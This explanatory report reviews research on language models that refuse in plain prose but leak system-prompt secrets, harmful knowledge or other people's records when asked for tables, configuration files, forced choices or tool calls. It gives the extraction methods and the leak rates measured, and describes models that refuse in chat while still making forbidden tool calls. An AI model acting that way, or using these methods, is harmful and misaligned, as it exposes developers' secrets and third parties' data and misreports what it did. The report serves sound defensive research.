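# Information leakage through structured formats when language models refuse in plain language

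## How refusals work and what a structured format is

A language model can refuse to reveal something when a user asks in ordinary prose, then reveal it when the reply is a table, a configuration file, a block of code, a choice from a fixed list or a message to another program. Security researchers study this as a kind of information leakage. It matters most to businesses that let the public use a model with access to confidential material. It can also expose dangerous knowledge that models pick up in training.

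Suppose a teapot shop has an assistant on its website. The shop's written instructions to the assistant include the opening hours, the returns policy, and a discount code, KETTLE15, which the assistant must keep secret until it goes public next Monday. A customer asks about upcoming codes, and the assistant replies that it can't share unreleased offers. A few minutes later, in the same conversation, the customer asks for a summary of the assistant's configuration. The assistant lists one setting per line, including the shop's name, the thirty-day returns window, and, under promotions, KETTLE15. The shop's instructions were the same for both replies, but the form of the request and of the answer had changed.

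### Where a refusal comes from

A language model reads the conversation so far as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, and repeats. A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request as its training or instructions direct, and the model generates it the same way. The words of the refusal are the most likely continuation, and no separate mechanism switches on to block the answer.

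Companies make that continuation likely in two ways. One is safety training, which they do before releasing the model to the public. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model on example conversations, some of which end in a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate responses, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) says that most current defences against leaking confidential instructions rely on refusals learned this way.

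The other way is to tell the model in a system prompt, a set of instructions that it reads before the user's messages. The developer, here the company that builds an application on somebody else's model, writes this prompt and usually uses it to set out the assistant's role, its policies and the tools it may use. Some developers also put passwords and access keys there, against standard security advice, as Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) note in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. The teapot shop put its discount code there.

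When the developer and the user want different things, the developer is supposed to win. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own fixed rules come at the top, then OpenAI's system-level rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then a layer of defaults that context can override. Text that arrives in a quoted document or a tool's output has no authority at all unless a higher instruction grants it some. (OpenAI keeps the word "system" for its own messages and speaks of "developer messages" for its customers' instructions. Researchers mostly say "system prompt" for either.)

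The October 2025 edition of the same document covers the teapot case almost exactly. It compares the assistant to a customer-service agent who may use a training manual to answer questions but should not hand it over. By default, the model should not reveal a developer's instructions, even in "paraphrased, structural, or procedural forms" from which someone could reconstruct them. A configuration summary is a structural form, so the assistant broke the written rule as clearly as if it had read the code out. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further revision of the specification in August 2026, but the listed changes concern other matters, such as teenagers' relationships with assistants and false premises in questions.

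A model's trained behaviour can differ from the written rules it is meant to follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models fall short of the specification, and two of them bear directly on formats. Training can't cover every situation that comes up in real use, and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a situation unlike the ones it trained on. A model trained on thousands of refusals of plain questions may have learned to withhold the content, or only to refuse questions that look like those, and its replies to plain questions won't show which it learned.

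Models also have to learn to prioritize the developer over the user. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models at the time often gave a developer's system prompt no more weight than text from an untrusted stranger. They generated training examples in which instructions of different priority conflict, and found that training on these made models much more resistant to attacks, including types not seen in training. This training makes models more likely to follow the higher-priority instructions but can't guarantee it, because, as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out, the labels "system" and "user" are conventions inside one stream of tokens, and the model has to infer which parts have priority.

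Access control works differently. If the shop had kept the code in a database that requires a login, access would depend on who was asking, and it would make no difference whether the request was polite, in French or laid out as a table. If the login failed, the code would never leave the database. The assistant in the example had already read the code, and the probability that it would reveal the code to the customer depended on wording. It also could not check identities. OpenAI states that a model behind its programming interface cannot determine whether the user and the developer are different people.

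Developers can't fix this by making models refuse more without risking over-refusal, where models decline legitimate requests. Formatting is among the most ordinary things people ask for. In one example in the specification, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for the names, class years and phone numbers as a spreadsheet file. The output is full of personal data, but OpenAI marks the conversion as correct and a refusal as a violation, since the user supplied the data and already has it. The teapot shop's assistant did much the same thing, but with text that belonged to somebody else.

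### What a structured format is

A structured format is text laid out by fixed rules so that software can read it. Below is one invented stock list, two rows long, in three common formats. CSV (comma-separated values) puts each record on a line and separates the fields with commas:

```
product,stock
Teapot,12
Mug,40
```

JSON, which programs use widely to exchange data, labels every value and encloses records in brackets:

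```
[{"product": "Teapot", "stock": 12},
 {"product": "Mug", "stock": 40}]
```

YAML, common in configuration files, does the same job with indentation:

```
- product: Teapot
  stock: 12
- product: Mug
  stock: 40
```

A code block is a stretch of a reply set apart as program text, and it can also hold data. For example, a line of Python that assigns 12 to a variable called `teapot_stock` records the same fact as the first row. The words stay legible in all three formats, unlike in ciphers and encodings such as Morse code, where a reader has to decode the characters first.

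A structured output is a model response that must follow a format set by the user or the application. Much commercial use of language models now depends on structured outputs, because the model's output is often read by a program. A person can understand "about a dozen teapots, I think", but stock-control software needs the number 12 in a numeric field. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs* lists errors that can otherwise break an application: invalid syntax, missing fields, and values of inconsistent type.

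Language models usually produce JSON when asked, but software needs more reliability than that. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which the company had trained specifically on complicated layouts, matched the required layout only 93% of the time on an internal benchmark. OpenAI raised the figure to 100% with constrained decoding, which restricts the model at each step to tokens that keep the output valid.

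The developer supplies a schema, which describes the fields the reply must contain and the type of value each may hold. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what text may come next. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software sets the probability to zero for any token the grammar doesn't allow. The model then picks from the remaining tokens. The software recalculates the allowed set after each token because it keeps changing. For example, an opening brace is allowed at the start of a JSON object but not halfway through a field's name.

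The procedure controls only the shape of the output. It doesn't check whether a value is true or whether the user is allowed to have it, so a discount code that should stay secret still passes as a valid string.

A refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't share that" is not valid JSON. If the grammar applied without exception, a model would have to put its refusal inside one of the permitted fields or fill the fields as asked. OpenAI's service makes an exception: it lets the model refuse and returns the refusal in a separate field outside the schema, where the application's code can detect it. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, describes this as a route for refusals on safety grounds, with no guarantee that it covers refusals for other reasons, such as keeping a shop's discount code secret.

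### Three kinds of withheld information

"The model should not have said that" can describe three rather different situations, and evidence about one does not apply directly to the others.

Some information, such as detailed instructions for making a weapon, is harmful no matter who has it. The model learned this information in training, so it is present wherever the model is used, and an application developer cannot delete it by editing a prompt. The model's maker sets the rule against giving it out, and in OpenAI's specification neither developers nor users can override that rule.

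Developers' instructions and secrets can be confidential without being harmful. The shop will print KETTLE15 on a poster next week, so the code is confidential only because the shop says so, and the shop could have left it out of the system prompt. A single prompt can also mix information the assistant may share with information it may not. OpenAI gives the example of a store whose developer message contains a rule about refunds, which the assistant may share with customers, and a rule about using a sympathetic tone, which it may not. The assistant has to answer questions about refunds without quoting the rule about tone.

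A model may also have to protect personal and business records, such as orders, medical notes and contracts, that enter the conversation through an uploaded file, a search or a database query. Whether it should reveal a record depends on who is asking. A shop's model should give a customer the delivery address on her own order but not give it to her neighbour, so a rule against discussing any address wouldn't work. The model, or another part of the system, has to keep track of who each record belongs to.

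Here, "confidential context" means anything the model can read during a conversation that the user is not entitled to see, including developers' secrets and other people's records. It does not include harmful knowledge, which safety training concentrates on heavily. A model could therefore refuse firmly to help with weapons but reveal its system prompt fairly easily, because the text of a system prompt usually looks harmless.

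### Three ways a format enters

The simplest kind of structured format is a requested rendering. In an ordinary chat, the user asks for some content as a table or a configuration file, and the model writes it that way. No grammar restricts the output, so the model could refuse in plain words at any token. If it leaks information, it does so while still free to write something else. The teapot case is an example.

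A fixed set of answers removes some of those alternatives. In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the listed options. Sometimes the list is only an instruction in the prompt, and sometimes constrained decoding enforces it through an enum field, which accepts only certain values, such as F or C for a temperature unit. If no option amounts to "I decline" and the service has no separate channel for refusals, the model has to pick one anyway. Each pick reveals little, at most log₂ N bits for N options. One answer out of four reveals at most two bits, while a random code of eight letters and digits holds about 41. But even a small disclosure can matter, such as whether a named person appears in a file. Under OpenAI's specification, the model should refuse when a user asks whether its hidden instructions contain a particular word, because "yes" would be a leak and a false "no" would be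 a lie.

A tool call is a structured message that goes to software instead of the user. In it, the model names a function to run and supplies its arguments, the values the function needs. The developer first lists the available functions and describes what each one does. When the model judges that one would help, it writes a tool call. The application runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2024, a customer wants to see last May's late orders, and the model turns this request into a database query with a table name, a list of columns and some conditions. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* treats formatted replies and tool arguments as separate features, each with its own setting, because they go to different places.

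Whether information leaks depends partly on where the model's output goes. The teapot shop's assistant might refuse in the chat to give the code while writing it into the arguments of a call to an outside mailing service. The customer would see only the refusal, and an output filter (a separate check on the model's response before delivery) would miss the code if it inspected only the chat. OpenAI asks its models to weigh four things before a call that involves sensitive data: how sensitive the data are, whether the recipient is trustworthy, what side effects the tool has, and whether the user's request covers the disclosure.

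### Measuring the gap

To find out whether format affects whether a model refuses, a tester has to keep the request the same and change only its format. A paired test does this by putting each request in two formats and counting the cases in which the model refuses one and answers the other.

Suppose a tester has 50 requests for information a model should withhold. In plain language, the model refuses 40 and answers 10. The tester sets aside the 10 it answered, because there was no refusal for a structured format to get around. The tester then puts the 40 refused requests in a structured format, and the model answers 10 of them. The gap is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

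The more common statistic is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the model gives what it should have withheld. It often differs from the previous statistic, though the two sound alike. In the example, the attack success rate in plain language is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If the structured form also gets answers to the 10 requests that the tester set aside, its rate over the full set is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The same experiment then yields 20%, 25% and 40%, all correct, so a reader has to know the denominator before comparing figures from different papers. Sahu and colleagues count a success only where the model refuses the direct request and then discloses the content in another form. They also drop every system prompt that leaked under direct questioning, so their attack success rate corresponds to the 25%.

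Researchers also have to decide what counts as a leak. Sahu and colleagues include partial and paraphrased disclosures, whereas Zoppi Serpa and colleagues plant a random 16-character string and require an exact match. The looser standard catches more real leaks but relies more on judgement. The choice matters a good deal with structured outputs, because a model that is required to fill a field may make something up. OpenAI warns developers that its models try to satisfy the schema even when the input is unrelated to it. If the shop's assistant had invented the code TEAPOT20 to fill the promotions line, the summary would have looked like a leak without disclosing anything.

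Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so a model that refused a request once may answer it on a second try, even in the same format. Suppose the tester repeats the 40 refused requests in plain language and the model now answers 3. Then about 3 of the 10 structured successes might have happened anyway, and the format accounts for closer to 7 out of 40, or 17.5%. A paired test without that repeat run tends to overstate the format's effect, especially for requests the model was already close to answering.

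## Tests that ask for confidential instructions in prose and in structured formats

Sahu and colleagues ran a paired test of this kind on system prompts that contained confidential information. The seven models they tested include GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and LLaMA-3-8B, all older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. They focused on applications that rely on an instruction to refuse and avoid the extra cost of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

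### How the test worked

The researchers started with 80 invented system prompts. One example is two sentences long and is much like the teapot shop's prompt without the opening hours and returns policy. It gives the model a key made of three ordinary words and a number, and tells the model not to reveal, repeat or refer to the key.

Direct questions in plain language made 34 of the 80 prompts leak. Sahu and colleagues kept only the other 46, so their results can't show how often a typical system prompt leaks.

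They then asked for the content of the remaining prompts in 13 representations, which fall into four classes:

- Character-level disguises change the letters according to a rule, as simple ciphers do.
- Symbolic encodings replace the letters with other symbols, as Morse code does.
- Data and configuration formats leave the words alone and put them in a layout for software to read, like the stock lists shown earlier.
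- Log and protocol formats also leave the words alone, but lay them out like the short technical records that computers keep or exchange.

Data formats and log formats both count as structured formats.

A language model judged the responses. The attack success rate for a representation is the share of the protected prompts that leaked in it, in full, in part or in paraphrase. Sahu and colleagues left longer conversations, and attacks that use tools, for later work.

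### Readable formats leaked the most

The table below gives the average attack success rate in each class for four of the models, calculated from the rates Sahu and colleagues published for each representation.

| Class | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini-2.5-flash | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and configuration formats | 70% | 77% | 54% | 81% |
| Log and protocol formats | 49% | 39% | 35% | 60% |
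| Character-level disguises | 21% | 22% | 11% | 34% |
| Symbolic encodings | 8% | 16% | 5% | 17% |

On all four models, data and configuration formats leaked the most and symbolic encodings the least, with a gap of 48 to 64 percentage points. LLaMA-3-8B had the highest leak rate in every class of format, and Gemini-2.5-flash had the lowest. GPT-4.1-mini is about two years newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, but it did only slightly better on data formats and did worse on log formats.

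Disclosure rates fall as the format disguises the text more heavily. All four models disclosed protected content in data formats more than half the time, even though a key in a configuration file is still the string of letters that the system prompt told the model to protect. Many people would expect the opposite order, because a natural explanation for these leaks is that the model fails to recognise disguised text, so it would refuse to write out a key but would write the same key in Morse code. If that were the main problem, rates should rise with heavier disguise.

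The low rates for symbolic encodings are weaker evidence than the high rates for data formats, because a small model may be bad at Morse code. If it agrees to the request and produces gibberish, or answers correctly but the judge can't decode the answer, the case counts as protected even though the model never refused. Some of the difference between the classes could therefore come from lack of skill. This doesn't weaken the argument against the disguise explanation, which depends only on the high rates in formats that keep the words readable and so hide nothing from the model.

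The models may still have failed to recognise the purpose of the request. Sahu and colleagues suggest that models treat such requests as harmless reformatting, but this explanation needs separate evidence.

Some of the leakage could also come from randomness in a model's replies, because a second try might work by chance. Requests for symbolic encodings were also second tries, so they give a rough idea of how much. They worked between 5% and 17% of the time, far less often than requests for data formats.

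Both classes of structured format leaked more on average, but results varied so much within each class that the average is a poor guide to any single format. On GPT-4.1-mini, the three data and configuration formats leaked 44, 42 and 11 of the 46 prompts, and the four log and protocol formats leaked between 6 and 42. All seven formats keep the words readable. Each format also needs its own wording and suggests its own purpose, so the study can't separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the task that the request suggests.

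### Two ways of adding up the same results

The paper's summary table gives higher figures. For data and configuration formats, it lists 98% for GPT-4.1-mini, 96% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 74% for Gemini-2.5-flash and 96% for LLaMA-3-8B. The models' averages, in the same order, are 70%, 77%, 54% and 81%.

The 98% leak rate given for data formats on GPT-4.1-mini can't be an average, because the leakiest of the three formats leaked 44 of 46 prompts, or 96%. It does match the share of prompts that leaked in at least one of the three formats, which is 45 of 46. Sahu and colleagues appear to have used this measure for four models, in every class of format. For the other three models in the study, the class figures match plain averages. The summary table therefore mixes two statistics, and two models that behaved identically could have very different figures in it.

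The average applies to a user who picks one format and tries once, while the at-least-one count applies to a user who tries every format in the class, which takes only a little patience. However, the at-least-one count tends to grow with the number of formats in a class, and a prompt has four chances to leak among the log and protocol formats but only two among the symbolic encodings.

Using the averages instead of the summary table changes the comparison between classes. In the summary table, log formats are slightly ahead of data formats on LLaMA-3-8B, at 98% and 96%, and the two tie on Gemini-2.5-flash. On the averages, data formats lead by about 20 points on both models. The figure for character-level disguises on LLaMA-3-8B changes even more, from 78% in the summary table to an average of 34%.

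The paper's headline claims need similar care. The abstract reports success rates above 70% for structured formats, but Gemini-2.5-flash averages well below that. The conclusion describes rates often above 90%, though none of the four models averages 90% in any class. The central finding still holds because symbolic encodings come last on either count and the difference from data formats remains large.

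The number of prompts also seems to vary between models, so the seven models probably did not all face the same set. With 46 prompts, each prompt accounts for 2.17 percentage points, and every rate for a single format should be a multiple of that. The rates for the four models in the table all fit this pattern, apart from one probable misprint. The rates for the other three models fit totals of about 29, 30 and 34 prompts. Sahu and colleagues may have dropped prompts that a particular model revealed when asked directly, or left out responses that failed for technical reasons.

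Small numbers of prompts make the rates less precise. If a format's true rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way with 46 prompts and about 18 points with 30. The difference between data formats and symbolic encodings is much larger than either margin, but a ten-point difference between two models in a single format is little evidence of a real difference.

### Rewriting the system prompts

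Sahu and colleagues also tested a defence in which a reasoning model rewrote the confidentiality instructions in the system prompts once, before deployment. The tested models then used the rewritten prompts, with no retraining and no extra reasoning when a user asked a question.

The rewriting adds three kinds of rules. Non-disclosure rules forbid the model from revealing the secret verbatim, in part, or in any form that could be used to reconstruct it. Refusal triggers require it to decline requests that would convert, encode or otherwise expose protected content. Priority rules put confidentiality above any formatting instruction from the user.

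In the published example, the two sentences about the key become a description of the model as security-focused, followed by a short list of constraints. One constraint forbids the model even to acknowledge that the key exists. The list doesn't name any format or mention conversion. Sahu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a prompt written against particular tricks may fail against a new one.

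The rewritten prompts leaked less in data and configuration formats on all four models:

| Model | Average before | Average after | At least one format, before | At least one format, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 36% | 98% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77% | 25% | 96% | 43% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 54% | 6% | 74% | 11% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 81% | 57% | 96% | 76% |

The average fell by almost nine-tenths on Gemini-2.5-flash but by less than a third on LLaMA-3-8B. A user who tried all three formats on GPT-4.1-mini would still have extracted something from 31 of the 46 rewritten prompts. Log and protocol formats followed the same pattern, falling from 35% to 5% on Gemini-2.5-flash and from 60% to 48% on LLaMA-3-8B. The average for character-level disguises on LLaMA-3-8B went from 34% to 36%, a change well within the margin of error.

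Based on these results, rewriting the prompts is worth trying but unsafe to rely on. The results don't show which part of the rewriting works, because the new prompts are longer, firmer and better organised than the old ones and contain all three kinds of rule. A developer who wanted to add only a sentence or two wouldn't know which to choose.

Using the same model to rewrite the prompts and judge the leaks also weakens the measurement, because the model may apply the same definition of disclosure to both tasks. If that definition omits some way of revealing the secret, the model could miss those leaks, and the rewritten prompts would look safer than they are.

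Sahu and colleagues also don't report how often the judge agreed with a human reader. This matters most for partial and paraphrased leaks, which the published rates don't separate from verbatim ones. Using a second judge from a different company, or searching the responses for the exact key, would help show whether the improvement is real. The drop from 54% to 6% is unlikely to be due to the judge's errors alone, but the smaller changes on LLaMA-3-8B are less certain.

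The study also doesn't measure how much less useful the new rules make the model. If the teapot shop adopts a rewritten prompt that puts confidentiality above formatting, the assistant might stop putting KETTLE15 in a configuration summary, but it might also stop giving customers the opening hours as a table. A model that refused every formatting request would get a perfect score on this test, even though it would be useless for much of its job.

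In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested four other ways of strengthening the text of a system prompt on three small open models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used 50 system prompts modelled on real applications, 200 attack requests for each model, and about 100 ordinary requests for each system prompt. A judge model scored the amount of leaked information and the quality of replies to the ordinary requests, each from 1 to 10.

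The four defences scored between 6.0 and 7.6 for quality but between 5.3 and 7.1 for leakage, where a lower score is better. Two stronger defences, which replaced the text of the system prompt with strings of learned numbers, brought leakage below 2 but also lowered quality to between 4.0 and 5.3. Yang and colleagues used a broad mix of attacks and didn't separate structured formats, so their scores can't be converted into the percentages that Sahu and colleagues report. But their results suggest that the large improvement on Gemini-2.5-flash may have come with lower quality.

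Yang and colleagues also examined live applications and found that about 52% of those that leaked had confidentiality instructions in their system prompts. The instructions therefore failed in many applications, but measuring how much they helped would also require the share of non-leaking applications that had them.

To find out why such instructions fail, the researchers examined attention weights in the three small models, which indicate how much a model draws on each earlier token as it produces the next one. When an attack succeeded, the model gave less weight to the confidentiality instruction and more to the user's request than when an attack failed. The difference was already present at the first token of the reply. This correlation doesn't prove that the shift in attention caused the leaks, but a causal link would help explain why wording matters, because the model has to weigh an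 instruction in the system prompt against the user's latest request.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested stricter wording on tool calls in *The Claws in Plain Sight* and also found uneven effects across models. They gave five DeepSeek and Claude configurations an invented customer profile and a note that falsely presented personal details as necessary for the task. Disclosure fell from 66.7% of sessions under the weakest of four privacy policies to 26.7% under the strictest. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while the three Claude configurations disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions. Each policy was tested in only 30 sessions, but the results are consistent with those from rewritten prompts. A developer who finds wording that works on one model needs to test it again before using it on another.

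### Newer models

No known study repeats this test on models released in 2026. A replication would need to ask for the same confidential content in plain language and in each class of format, and report results for each model separately. Studies with other aims have done parts of this.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of plain-language requests on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, each of which had a secret number to protect. The researchers asked for the number in five ways, from a polite question to an order to ignore all earlier instructions, and repeated this with four different secrets. The models refused all 160 requests, but the researchers still recovered information about the secret by running decoding programs on the models' other outputs. So refusing every direct request doesn't prove that a newer model keeps its secrets. However, this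 kind of leak is different from writing out a secret in a configuration file, and a model could be prone to one and not the other.

The closest evidence on structured formats comes from Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, who used code, configuration and data formats in 601 conversations with 51 models and never recovered the exact secret. Nearly all of those models had already resisted the audit's earlier techniques, so the result is weak evidence about the many models that had not.

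## Experiments with fixed answer choices and tool calls

In the tests on system prompts, a model could write anything, including a refusal. Many applications restrict its output more. A survey tool may accept only one of four answers, and stock-control software requires a function name and some arguments. Researchers have tested both situations, mostly with requests for harmful information or for other people's records. The rates in these tests are not directly comparable with the rates for keys in system prompts, but both sets of tests examine whether a refusal learned in prose carries over to other kinds of output.

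### Choosing from a list of harmful answers

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested forced choices on 14 models. They used 300 questions that each ask how to do something harmful. Each question has four possible answers, all of them harmful, and none lets the model decline. The questions divide equally among public disorder, deception of institutions, violence, fraud and property crime, and invasion of privacy. Annotators wrote them in Chinese, and the team then had them translated into English.

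Each model received each question in seven formats. One was the question alone. Three added the answer choices and told the model, more and more explicitly, to choose one. The other three also asked the model to elaborate on its choice, in increasing detail. The requirement to choose was only an instruction in the prompt, so a model could still refuse in plain language in every format.

The experiments measure failure in two ways. Suppose the teapot shop forbids its assistant to advise on removing tea stains, because the wrong method ruins the glaze. A customer lists four methods and asks which is best. If the assistant replies with only the letter B, the reply doesn't count as a failure. If it picks B and argues for it, the reply counts towards the attack success rate. If it explains how much powder to use and how long to leave it on, the reply also meets a stricter standard, which requires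 steps or details that someone could act on.

The table gives attack success rates for six of the models on the Chinese questions.

| Model | Question alone | Must choose | Must choose and explain | Must also give a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 21.7% | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 56.0% | 72.3% | 49.0% |
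| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3% | 16.0% | 78.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 87.7% |

GPT-4o rose from 1.0% to 31.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.0% to 72.3%, while GPT-5 barely changed. In English, GPT-4o reached a similar 34.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse, at 96.7%.

On the stricter measure, the average across models rose from 4.7% for the question alone to 53.4% when the model had to choose and explain. The ordinary attack success rate in that format averaged 56.3%, so about 95% of the successes contained usable detail. The English average rose almost as much, from 5.0% to 51.7%. Models differed widely, with stricter rates on the Chinese questions of 1.3% for GPT-5 and 91.3% for Mistral-7B. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview was not measurably safer than the older Gemini-2.5-Pro. Their ordinary success rates were 43.3% and 39.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

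Chen and colleagues calculate their rates over all 300 questions, including any that a model answered harmfully in open form. This hardly matters for GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2, but Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 39.7% of the open questions, so a large part of its 94.0% rate can't be attributed to format. A low rate on open questions doesn't prove that the model refused them, because a harmless answer also counts as a failed attack.

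### What the options contribute

The user supplies the four answers, so the prompt already contains harmful content. A user who can list them already knows something about the subject, and the model's choice among them adds little. Any further information has to come from the model's explanation. The stricter measure excludes generic restatement, but it doesn't separate details the model added from details already in the options. The 53.4% figure is therefore a better measure of how often models cooperate than of how much new information they reveal.

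To test how much the options matter, Chen and colleagues kept the harmful question but replaced the harmful answers with harmless, plausible ones. On four models, the stricter rate fell from 26.7–71.0% to 0.0–2.0%, though the models still chose an answer most of the time. The models therefore mostly elaborate on the options listed, and a multiple-choice layout doesn't by itself make them produce harmful detail.

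Four results for GPT-4o on the Chinese questions suggest that the options and the instruction work in combination. The attack success rate was 1.0% for the question alone, 1.3% with the options but no instruction to choose, and 8.7% when the model was asked to answer and explain without the options. With both the options and the instruction, it was 31.0%, far more than the two separate effects would add up to.

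The effect of asking for an explanation is less clear. GPT-4o's rate stayed at 30.0% when the researchers asked it to give only its choice, and they infer that the demand for an explanation matters less than the options. But their definition doesn't count a bare letter, so GPT-4o may have written out the text of its choice, or the judges may have counted bare choices anyway. The result also doesn't hold for Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate rose from 16.0% to 78.0% when it had to explain its choice. Part of that increase could come from the counting rule, since single-letter answers would start to count once the model gave reasons for them.

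Adding a request for a concrete procedure made most models safer. The average on the Chinese questions fell by 21.4 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 78.0% back to 6.0%. The drop in English was only about 5 points. These results show that the models could still refuse multiple-choice questions. Asking for a procedure may make the harm easier to notice, but the seven formats change several things at once, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a cause.

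*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used a standard test of hazardous knowledge, which helps show whether the results above depend on lists in which every answer is harmful. The test has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, each with one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. The researchers also made an open version of each question by removing the options, and asked it ten times to Llama-3.1-8B and eight times to Qwen3-8B.

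Both models answered almost every multiple-choice question, including those that Llama-3.1-8B refused more than half the time in open form. The researchers asked the open questions repeatedly, so a second attempt alone can't explain the difference. The models were also about as accurate on questions they tended to refuse as on questions they never refused. A user who doesn't know the answer can therefore learn it from the letter the model picks, even though the model usually withholds it in prose.

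Epifantsev and colleagues traced the effect to the instruction to reply with a letter, and found that internal signals of refusal were weaker in multiple-choice form. Their findings differ from the GPT-4o results partly because the measurements differ. Epifantsev and colleagues looked only at the most likely next token, which shows whether the model starts to answer. The GPT-4o figures measure harmful text, which the model is much more likely to write when the list includes something harmful to discuss.

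Chen and colleagues also had three models write 300 more Chinese questions each. On the set written by GPT-5, GPT-5 reached 82.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 99.7%, although each scored only 5.3% on the open versions. Those rates deserve some caution because a model-written question may be ambiguous enough to have a harmless answer, which the model can give in open form but not when all four listed answers count as harmful. The researchers treat these questions as a stress test and did not apply the stricter measure to them. Still, the results give reason not to treat GPT-5's 1.7% as a fixed property of the model.

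### Giving the model a way to decline

The simplest change Chen and colleagues tried was adding a fifth answer that amounts to refusing. They kept the four harmful answers unchanged and used the English questions, in the format that asks for a choice and an explanation.

| Model | Four harmful answers | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |
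| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |

All six models could already refuse in plain words before the change. Making refusal one of the ways to complete the task was enough to get five of them to refuse. The most striking case is DeepSeek-V3.2, which gave a harmful answer to nearly every question until the list offered an alternative, so it evidently could identify the questions as harmful.

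Llama-3.1-8B picked the refusal option only 2.0% of the time. It refused in its own words in another 33.3% of cases and answered harmfully in the rest, so the extra option made almost no difference. Developers who add a refusal option to a form or response schema would have to check that their model uses it.

The refusal option may also act as a hint that something is wrong with the question. A safety instruction in the system prompt brought GPT-4o down to the same 1.3% with no change to the list. If the option does act as a hint, models might also decline harmless questions that include it, and developers should count those refusals too.

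Chen and colleagues confirmed this worry in a small training experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals, and the model learned to refuse the layout, even when the questions were harmless. They then trained it on 210 harmful questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones in the same layout. On 60 new harmful questions, the attack success rate fell from 65.0% to zero. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%.

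Zero out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The training and test questions also shared one format, so the experiment can't show whether the model would also refuse in a table or a tool call. It does show that over-refusal was avoidable here, and that a test with only harmful questions would have missed it.

### Refusing in text while calling a tool

A model with tools can refuse a request in the chat and still make the tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens. They tested six models in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

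The models worked with simulated tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. The tools returned invented records containing planted personal details. In seven scenarios per field, the user asked for data they had no right to, usually under a pretext such as an emergency or a claim of authority. In two more, the request was legitimate. Every scenario was run with three kinds of system prompt: a neutral one, one instructing the model to check that each call was authorised, and one encouraging it to use its tools freely. There were 17,420 usable runs, of which 13,533 involved an illegitimate request.

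They count a run as divergent if the model attempts at least one forbidden call but its final message refuses and contains none of the planted details. They count it as a leak if the model attempts a forbidden call and planted details also appear in its text. No run can be both. In the teapot shop, a run would be divergent if the assistant looked up a neighbour's order and then told the customer that it can't discuss other people's orders. It would be a leak if the assistant looked up the order and read out the address.

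The table shows the outcomes of the illegitimate requests under the neutral prompt, then under the safety-reinforced prompt. The remaining runs had a forbidden call but neither a refusal nor a leak.

| Model | No forbidden call | Divergent | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% → 95% | 2% → 1% | 11% → 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% → 73% | 21% → 7% | 46% → 19% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% → 57% | 4% → 5% | 48% → 33% |
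| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% → 38% | 4% → 7% | 42% → 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% → 64% | 8% → 6% | 46% → 22% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% → 60% | 7% → 4% | 57% → 31% |

Safety instructions helped every model, but all six still had some divergent runs. There were 219 in total, about 5% of the illegitimate requests under the safety-reinforced prompt. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of these runs and two in the other 52. Even under this prompt, open leaks were more common than divergence for five of the six models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both fell to about 1%.

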